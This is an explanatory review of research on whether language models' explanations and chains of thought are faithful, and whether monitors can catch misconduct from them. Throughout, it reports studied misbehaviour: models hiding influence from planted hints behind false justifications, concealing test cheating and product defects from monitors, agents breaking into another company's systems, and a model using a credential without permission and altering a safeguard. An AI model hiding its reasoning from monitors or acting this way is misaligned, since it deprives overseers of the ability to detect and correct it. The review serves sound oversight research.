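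Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned the idea into a score. A predictor, which is another language model, sees a question, the first model's answer and a similar question. It predicts the first model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. Since it sees the original answer both times, an explanation gets no credit for repeating it. The score is called normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

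NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor guesses the benefits agent's decisions on 100 claims. It gets 80 right without explanations and 85 with them, a gain of 5 out of a possible 20, so NSG is 25%. If the predictor had gone from 50 right to 55, NSG would be 10%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction with explanations, and a negative score means the explanations made the predictor less accurate. NSG measures the net change, so a gain of 5 may mean that the explanations corrected 9 guesses and spoiled 4.

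Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most pairs asked about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave, and the second question in these pairs described another real case that differed in at most two details. NSG, the share of prediction errors that a model's explanations removed, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% when averaged over five predictors. Larger models scored higher in the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Models gave some explanations before their answers and some after, so the scores don't measure only post-hoc explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with both people and models making the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues describe that study's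 findings as positive.

Some explanations were much worse than average. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again killing the men. Misleading explanations did not generally conceal social bias, though. In the income-prediction task, they were more common when the person's education changed than when their sex or race did.

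To test whether models' explanations draw on knowledge of themselves that other models lack, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the borrowed ones. This is evidence of privileged access, but the effect is small. The borrowed explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, which suggests that much of the explanations' usefulness comes from describing why anyone would give that answer.

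### Good predictions from a false explanation

An explanation can help a reader predict an agent's decisions without describing their cause. Suppose caseworkers mostly attach suspicious notes to high-income claims, and the agent refuses claims because of the notes. If it explains its refusals by income, a reader will predict most of its decisions correctly. The predictions will be wrong only when a low-income claim has a note or a high-income claim doesn't. NSG can expose the error if the test includes enough such cases, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on which cases the tester chooses.

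A low NSG score can also mislead, because the score can fall when a model becomes more predictable. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a way of training models so that their behaviour and stated rules match. When the training changed the behaviour to fit the rules, the predictor's accuracy without any explanation rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less for the explanations to add and lowered NSG.

Inconsistent behaviour also limits the score. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60% of the time, no explanation can raise the accuracy of predictions on that question above 60%. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicted diabetes from patient records. Before it was trained to reason more briefly, the model relied almost entirely on glucose levels and named them as the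 deciding factor. After one version of the training, it still named raised glucose as the main risk, but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose levels, and NSG for the task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

In pairs of cases where the model's answer changed from one to the next, reading the original models' chain of thought made predictors 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate, although a perfect predictor would have gained 6 to 10 points. This is their most worrying result for anyone contesting a decision, because a claimant preparing an appeal wants to know what change in her case would have turned her refusal into a grant.

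## Does reasoning written before the answer show what decided it?

The claimant might get a better account of why her claim was refused if the office saved what the agent wrote before deciding. That text, called a chain of thought, can influence the decision, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Many researchers already treat chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used them, 244 presented them as a way of interpreting the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

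Reasoning can be written before an answer without having determined it. A caseworker who has already made up her mind can still write a page of reasons before she records her decision.

### Planting a hint

Researchers most often test this by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they attribute the change to the hint and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

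faithfulness rate = (switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted answer)

The rate excludes cases where the model keeps its answer, because the hint made no visible difference in them. In the benefits office, the old caseworker's note could serve as the hint. Suppose 100 claims are run without such a note and again with one, and 50 decisions switch from a grant to a refusal. If the agent's reasoning mentions the note in 20 of those 50, the rate is 40%. A few of the switches may be unrelated to the note's content, since adding almost any text can change a model's answer.

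According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They added features, such as a pattern in the position of the right answer or an authority's opinion, that changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. The shoppers in the stocking experiment likewise never mentioned position. An online essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that the question must have affected the answer in some way other than through the written reasoning, because cases with much the same reasoning had different answers.

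In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young. Ordinary models probably do so even less often, since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than they did.

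The Anthropic researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints but, as Young reports, mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time and wrote false justifications for the wrong answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, compares this kind of reasoning to a defence attorney building a plausible case for a conclusion someone else has already reached. A related experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) revealed similar copying without relying on what the model wrote. Researchers trained a small model on maths problems that contained hints to the answers, and it failed once they removed or replaced the hints.

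### Newer results, and how to count a mention

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. When Mehta told the models only to think step by step, they mentioned the hint they had been given in 20.7% of trials. GPT-5.2 did so in 2.0%. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference. But when Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them.

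The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint. In one such trial, the question asked what GDP stands for, and a tag marked a wrong answer as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer without mentioning the tag, so it left out nothing that had changed its answer. The follow-up question also told the models what to look for while the hint was still in the conversation, so a yes is poor evidence that a model had registered the hint while answering.

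The most important trials are those in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer and never mentioned the hint. The main experiment produced 382 of these. Mehta records that in 317 of them the model also denied the hint when asked, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.4% figure. The follow-up asked about both noticing the hint and being influenced by it, so the models may have said that they noticed it but that it didn't influence them.

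Mehta also tried telling models to check each question for hints before answering. When the questions contained no hints, 68.2% of the replies still counted as reporting one. But Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so a reply saying there were no hints would have counted too. The instruction may also have made the answers worse. In a separate experiment, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and models chose the hinted wrong answer 53.2% of the time instead of 29.5%, although the two groups of trials may have contained different questions.

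Young put 498 questions to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Added hints changed the answer 10,276 times, about a third of attempts. Like Anthropic, Young kept only these cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference.

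DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure for it. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. The choice of judge mattered a great deal. Young also scored every case by a second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

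| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
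| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Models acknowledged the professor's view less often than most other hints by the first method, and more often than any other hint by the second. The phrase search accepted any reasoning that mentioned the professor's view, whereas Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that view to reach its answer. A model can mention the professor and then give an unrelated argument for its answer. In the published figures, Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by the first method and top by the second, which contradicts Young's claim that the ranking of the models is stable across methods. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that on maths problems, models were more likely to acknowledge a hint that appealed to someone's opinion than a leaked answer, which fits the second method's results better than the first's.

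The right count depends on what the reader needs. Even a bare mention of the old note would help the claimant, because she could then challenge it. But someone who wants to know why the agent refused the claim needs the stricter count.

The claimant would also need to see the reasoning itself. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so their customers see the answer and at most a summary of the reasoning. This may also partly explain GPT-5.2's 2.0% in Mehta's study.

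### Altering the reasoning

A planted hint tests whether the reasoning leaves out one known influence, but not whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. To test that, researchers alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried four alterations on one of Anthropic's models, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

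Researchers cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If an AI benefits agent would refuse a claim after only the first sentence of its reasoning, the remaining sentences didn't decide the refusal. Results varied widely by subject. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could answer 96% of the questions in the easiest set correctly without any reasoning, which left little for the reasoning to change.

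The researchers also inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. One problem said that 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, and asked what share of the population owned at least four. The model had correctly calculated 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6% and, since that wasn't one of the answer choices, chose 4.67%. Here the answer clearly depended on the written calculation. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored its reasoning or read it and corrected the mistake.

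A longer text gives the network more passes before it answers, and it might use them for computation that the words don't describe. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the whole text with dots, which give the network the same extra passes, and found no gain in accuracy. That result doesn't hold for every model. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study at New York University in which dots worked in place of readable reasoning.

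Finally, they had another model reword the reasoning without seeing the question. If particular word choices carried information that human readers couldn't detect, rewording should have lowered accuracy. Accuracy changed little on almost all of the question sets.

The tests detect reasoning that had no effect on the answer, but such reasoning isn't necessarily false. A caseworker who knows at a glance that an income is over the limit may write down the correct rule afterwards. More capable models may produce more reasoning that has no effect on their answers. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did, perhaps because the larger model could answer more of the questions without reasoning.

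Quanta Magazine cites a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of chain-of-thought steps had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) investigates where in a chain the steps have the most influence, by corrupting steps at different positions and examining the model's internal states as well as its answers.

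### When the hint works through the words

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the planted-hint test wrongly classifies incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any account short enough to read has to leave out most of what a network computes. Reasoning that omits the hint might still correctly state the considerations that produced the answer.

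Researchers repeated the planted-hint test on three small models and, like others, found that in at least 80% of the cases where a model switched its answer, its chain of thought didn't mention the hint. They then ran other tests on those same chains of thought. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. They also retrained the models to unlearn single steps of the reasoning. For one model, at least half the chains they could test contained a step that, once unlearned, changed the answer the model gave when it didn't write out any reasoning.

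The paper's best evidence comes from mixing and matching questions and reasoning to measure how much of the hint's effect passes through the written text. In the formulas below, P is the probability of the hinted answer, and "new reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint, without mentioning it.

direct effect = P(question with hint, original reasoning) − P(question without hint, original reasoning)

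indirect effect = P(question without hint, new reasoning) − P(question without hint, original reasoning)

In the earlier example, the benefits agent refused the same claim 20% of the time without the old note and 70% with it. Suppose it refuses 30% of the time when the office adds the note but makes it use its original reasoning. The direct effect is then 10 points. If the office removes the note but pastes in the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it, the agent refuses 55% of the time, and the indirect effect is 35 points. Most of the note's influence would then pass through the text, for instance because the note led the agent to write down the stricter way of counting income. (The two effects needn't add up to the full 50 points.)

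When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three models on all three sets of questions. When the hint was a data tag that gave the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which suggests that the reasoning was more of an afterthought. The model they used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31% of the real ones, and only 36% of those it reported were real. But their conclusions held when they repeated the dot and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words.

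Another of their arguments is weaker. They had the models answer each question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of several chains of thought would mention the hint. For one model, when the hint was the professor's opinion, that chance was close to 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model often leaves the hint out for lack of room. But if only one chain in ten mentioned the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be about 81%. Lack of space doesn't seem to be the main problem either, since Young reports that in Anthropic's study the chains that didn't acknowledge the hint were longer than those that did. A claimant also gets only one decision, so a mention that would have appeared in another run doesn't help her.

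Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out the hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. In the example, the claimant could see and dispute the way of counting income that led to her refusal. But she would not learn that the note had prompted that choice, so the reasoning would still be incomplete for an appeal, even if every step in it contributed to the decision.

### Checking the tests themselves

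Researchers could settle disagreements between tests more easily if they knew how a model had actually reached its answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no separate way to find out, so they couldn't decide how much weight to give each of their tests. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) makes the same point about newer measures, which remain proxies without this ground truth. It adds that human judgement may be no more reliable, because people can't see the model's internal reasoning either.

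One remedy is to test a measure on models whose correct ranking researchers already know. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) did this with two models and several measures. All the measures distinguished the models, but one, which blocks parts of the network's access to the text, ranked them in the wrong order. However, the expected order seems to have come from labels of what the models had put into words, so this check depends on the disputed question of whether an omission counts as unfaithfulness.

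*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reviews other attempts and finds that their ground truth is tied to particular tasks, so a measure that works on those tasks may fail on others. It also warns that training a model to score well on one measure may not improve its scores on other measures. A better faithfulness score after such training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's reasoning has become a better guide to its decisions.

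### Whether to read it as thought at all

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of thinking. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, they call this text "intermediate tokens" and speculate that it works like an addition to the question that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not it means anything to a human reader. In Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compares it to mumbling words to jog one's memory.

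Their main evidence comes from networks that learned to find paths through mazes. The training data contained each maze, the path through it and the steps that a standard search algorithm had taken to find that path. The algorithm follows strict rules, so the researchers could check whether the steps a network wrote were valid. The validity of the steps was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The researchers then trained other networks with each maze paired with the steps for a different maze. These networks did as well as the first ones, or better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps, which suggests that a consistent pattern mattered more than what the steps meant.

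The experiment shows that a network can learn to benefit from text that doesn't describe how to solve the problem it is given, but not that a model trained on meaningful reasoning ignores the meaning. When Lanham and colleagues put a false figure into the text of their television problem, the model's answer followed that figure. Quanta Magazine reports that every researcher it spoke to accepted that negative findings about models' abilities, especially those of small open models, may not carry over to the newest models.

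Kambhampati and colleagues make the narrower, more defensible claim that nobody should use the reasoning text to judge whether an answer is right. They accept that people can sometimes read the text as reasoning, but think this may be accidental. In a study they describe, people who couldn't check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one when they also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it. They advise verifying the answer itself. That works well for a sum or a computer program, but verifying that a refusal is correct under the rules doesn't show whether it came from the note.

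By contrast, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and that anyone could look at the chain of thought behind a mathematical proof it produced in 2026. But OpenAI had released only a summary that two experts rewrote with another model's help, so outsiders can't use it to settle the question.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that readers shouldn't take everything in the reasoning text at face value, but thinks the text may contain enough for developers to monitor models in practice. METR suggests treating the text as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring memory or planning. On this view, the text should be most informative when a model can't do the task without it. Lanham and colleagues' results fit this view, since the reasoning mattered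 far more for algebra than for easy science questions. The benefits agent may need to write down figures to add up three payslips correctly, but it can give weight to an old note without mentioning it.

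## Can incomplete written reasoning still reveal a problem?

The benefits agent's reasoning can leave out the old note and still give the office a reason to stop the refusal letter. Suppose the agent writes that the third payslip won't open and that it will claim to have read all three. A reader learns nothing about the note but can see that the agent is about to make a false statement. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour, such as misconduct, from the information available to the observer. The observer is usually a second language model, called a monitor, which reads the first model's reasoning or actions and flags anything suspicious.

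Developers already use such monitors. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents, but it wasn't running at the time.

### Faithfulness without monitorability, and the reverse

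Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation, and monitorable if a reader can reach the right verdict from it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for one doesn't establish the other, and they describe a case in each direction.

In one experiment, a model called DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in computer code. The researchers found a pattern in its activations that tracked whether its written reasoning identified a flaw. When they suppressed that pattern, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that this step in the written reasoning corresponded to something in the model's computation.

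A panel of three OpenAI models then judged the analyses. The panel saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, but its ratings exactly matched the human ones only 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In one case, the panel unanimously accepted the model's claim that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, could make a program write past the end of its memory. Two human reviewers rejected the claim because the functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same character.

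In the second case, a monitor correctly separated answers that an authority's opinion had changed from answers it hadn't. Seven analyses of the model's activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so it remained unverified whether the reasoning was faithful. This example is weaker because a rule that looked only at the final answers did just as well, so the reasoning may have added nothing.

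### Do hard tasks force a model to reason in text?

A model has a limited number of layers, so it can do only so many steps of a calculation in one pass. If misconduct takes more steps to plan than that, the model may have to plan it in text, where a monitor can read it.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) attributes this distinction between necessary and unnecessary reasoning to two 2025 papers, one by Korbak and colleagues and one by Emmons and colleagues. Emmons and colleagues argued that models in earlier experiments had left planted hints out of their written reasoning because they could answer the questions without it, so the text could be a rationalisation. They found that monitors worked almost perfectly on tasks that did require written reasoning.

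Bürger and colleagues looked for failures on tasks of that second kind. In one, a small model called Qwen3-8B had to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 details about each patient. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without written reasoning. They then removed one detail at a time and sampled at least 1,000 chains of thought with and without it. From these they calculated the smallest share of correct diagnoses that the detail must have influenced:

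minimum share influenced = (rate with the detail − rate without it) ÷ rate with the detail

The benefits agent refused 70% of the time with the note and 20% without it, so the minimum is 50 in every 70 refusals, or 71%. For the thyroid patients, the minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone). The model's reasoning almost never treated either as a factor.

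Most of the influence of these details passed through the reasoning without appearing in it, much as Zaman and Srivastava found with the professor's opinion. The researchers tested whether the model had instead used the details only at the end, after reasoning through other parts of the diagnosis. They took reasoning written without a detail and added that detail at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

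The result doesn't show that a model could carry out a complicated plot without writing about it. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the behaviour itself needs many consecutive passes devoted to it, though they haven't tested this. Hiding a document from auditors might need that much planning, but being slightly harsher on claimants whose files contain an old note probably doesn't. The study also covered only models with up to 31 billion parameters. And a patient's sex can be a proper consideration in a diagnosis, so leaving it out of the written reasoning isn't misconduct.

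### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In OpenAI's monitorability evaluations, a model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and researchers compare the monitor's answer with ground truth (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). OpenAI's researchers set out this method in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). Guan, Wang and colleagues later released most of that paper's datasets and the code for its main score (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

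Some questions ask whether a planted change, such as a hint, influenced the answer. Others ask which steps the model took, for instance whether it used a particular theorem. A third group asks about a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score is called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

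The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it clears. If a monitor flags 80% of the refusals in which the agent skipped a payslip and clears 90% of the rest, it scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25.

Estimating the true positive rate for planted changes takes an extra step, because nobody knows which individual answers the changes influenced. Bürger and colleagues explain that the 2025 paper divides the share of answers whose reasoning cites the influence by the minimum share influenced. If the benefits agent's reasoning cites the note in 25 of 70 refusals (36%), and the note must have influenced at least 71% of them, the true positive rate is about 50%.

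The 2025 paper found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that monitors did substantially better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions and final outputs. Both findings held when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, released in September 2026.

### The drop in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for Astra compared with previous models. At most lengths of reasoning, monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that saw everything also generally scored lower. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs scored higher, but OpenAI doesn't count all of this as progress, since in one test they scored higher because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done.

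Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often very short or absent, which left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length. It remained in two others, including one where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions. In that test, Astra's reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for the answer, just as the benefits agent's reasoning might do for a refusal that the note had caused. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so someone reading only the answers would have been better off with Astra.

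Astra can also do many more tasks without any written reasoning, which weakens the argument that models need to write out their reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of the tasks a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Models can also sometimes change their written reasoning when they know someone is watching it.

OpenAI is still investigating the causes. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning by grading it, and quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over what it writes. This control grew during reinforcement learning and went together with the ability to work without written reasoning. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra has a "looped" design, which lets it reason more internally, but OpenAI has not categorically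 confirmed them.

An online commentary, *astra is hard to monitor*, objects that OpenAI doesn't consider changes in the training text, which may now include many descriptions of AI companies monitoring their models' reasoning. An earlier experiment suggests that such text could make reasoning harder to monitor. Researchers trained a model to conceal product defects from customers, then trained it on documents describing a monitor and a threat of shutdown. Concealment became harder to detect in the model's reasoning, even though none of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points to another possible cause, training that rewards something other than what the developer wants. It also lists accidental grading of the reasoning among the general risks.

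OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it respects security and safety restrictions more often than Sol. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misconduct and 73 of Sol's. The drop in monitorability makes this comparison harder to interpret, since a monitor that misses more misconduct raises fewer flags. But missed cases probably don't explain the whole difference. The published examples include using a secret credential without permission and altering a safeguard, which are visible in a model's actions, and monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

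Other developers report milder problems. Google DeepMind, quoted by Davies and Bearman, calls monitoring its Gemini 4 Argon model "more challenging compared to past models", but still finds the reasoning legible and informative. After adjusting for length, it found that the model had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic reported slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Mythos Preview. Its recent system cards, including the one for Claude Sonnet 5.5, also record some unfaithful reasoning, although Davies and Bearman describe the trend as improving. The companies use different tests, so these results don't show whose models are easiest to monitor.

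### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

If training can make reasoning less revealing, it might also make it more so. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for reasoning that helps predict what it does next. They have it respond to the same prompt several times, then calculate how likely each output would have been after each of the reasoning texts. Leaving out an adjustment for the output's length, the reward is:

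reward = log(probability of the output after its own reasoning) − log(average probability of that output after all the reasoning texts)

Suppose the benefits agent writes four reasoning texts about one claim, and the first ends in a refusal. That refusal has a probability of 0.8 after the first text and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 after the other three. The average is 0.4, so the reward is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. If all four texts had only promised to review the file carefully, the refusal would have been equally likely after each, and the reward would have been zero.

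The researchers also ignore differences among the most informative quarter of the texts, so that training concentrates on the rest. They penalise the model if a given piece of reasoning starts to lead to different outputs, which discourages it from giving ordinary words a private meaning. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn what would satisfy a particular one.

Researchers tested a new training method on three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor. The first had learned to reason briefly. On a set of hard science questions, its average monitorability, as judged by another model, had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

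The second model had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. Training reduced the cheating from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6%, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%. The monitor's false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%, but without the penalty for changed meanings it reached 20.1%.

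The third was the model trained to conceal product defects. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 24.5% of the time after training, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of these denials, up from 39.5%.

The training also helped with undamaged models. On three safety benchmarks, it made monitors 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether a response would be unsafe. But the method is untested on failures that arise naturally in stronger models, and it sometimes roughly doubled the length of the reasoning.

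It may also do little to help the claimant, because a reader can use the reasoning, like an explanation given afterwards, to predict a refusal without learning what caused it. The reward is based on comparing texts written about the same file, so a text earns no extra reward for mentioning an influence that affected all of them equally, as the note might have.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) directly rewards a model for disclosing what influenced its answer. The model receives a prompt with a planted influence, and a second model separately checks whether the answer followed the influence and whether the reasoning cited it as a reason for that answer. The first model gains 4 points if both are true, loses 2 if only one is, and gets 0 if neither is. The benefits agent would therefore get 4 points for refusing because of the note and admitting it, but 0 for ignoring the note. Unless another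 part of the training offset this, the agent would learn to follow bad influences as well as disclose them.

### Five conditions for useful monitoring

Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions. For each condition, they propose something developers should disclose. They chose these disclosures from 21 candidates, which they scored on qualities such as how informative they are and how easily outsiders can check them.

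| Condition | What can break it | What developers should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning exists, and complex tasks require it | The model reasons internally instead | Raw reasoning and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | It drifts into shorthand | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the actual computation | The text rationalises an answer already reached | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
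| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is weak, or the reasoning misleads it | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes |
| Reading it adds something to watching actions | The reasoning becomes too poor to help, or monitoring of actions improves | Results with actions only, reasoning only and both |

They compared this list with what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. No developer had reported on all five items, but they say at least one had reported on each. That seems generous for the third item, since they also say no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. All three companies publish something on the second, fourth and fifth items, but their tests and definitions differ.

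The third condition is also stricter than monitoring requires. The benefits agent's remark about the unopened payslip would alert the office even if the rest of its reasoning misrepresented why it refused the claim. The fifth condition tests more directly whether the reasoning is useful, and Davies and Bearman want developers to include cases in which the reasoning is biased. A monitor that reads a persuasive justification may let through an action that it would have flagged if it had seen only the action.

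Outside access to the raw reasoning matters most for checking the rest, because nobody can reproduce a developer's scores without it. Several developers set some precedent in early 2026, when they gave METR the raw reasoning of internal models for a pilot risk assessment. Davies and Bearman want evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification organisation, to repeat their comparison with similar access. They also hope that disclosure will make it embarrassing for a developer to let monitorability decline. But they acknowledge that OpenAI published the decline in Astra's monitorability, drew considerable scrutiny for it, and released the model anyway.

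## Can a model detect its own internal states?

When a model writes little or no reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra often does, an overseer can still ask it about its internal states. The answer is useful only if it depends on the model's activations. A convincing answer doesn't prove that it does, so researchers need to know what is in the activations before they ask, and one way to know is to insert something themselves.

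### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models using a method called concept injection. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, he asked a model to "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it answered. He then subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words, which should leave a pattern that represents bread in particular.

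In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network. He then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. While the model processed the question and wrote its answer, he added the pattern at the same layer:

altered activations = normal activations + strength × pattern

The question didn't mention bread, so until the model started writing, it could learn of the injection only from its activations. Lindsey counted a trial as a success if the answer was coherent, named the injected thought correctly, and reported the thought before mentioning the word. The last condition matters because a model can read its own output and infer what it has been pushed to talk about. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, then wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then noticed that something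 was odd.

With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's publicly released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the models did not answer yes more often.

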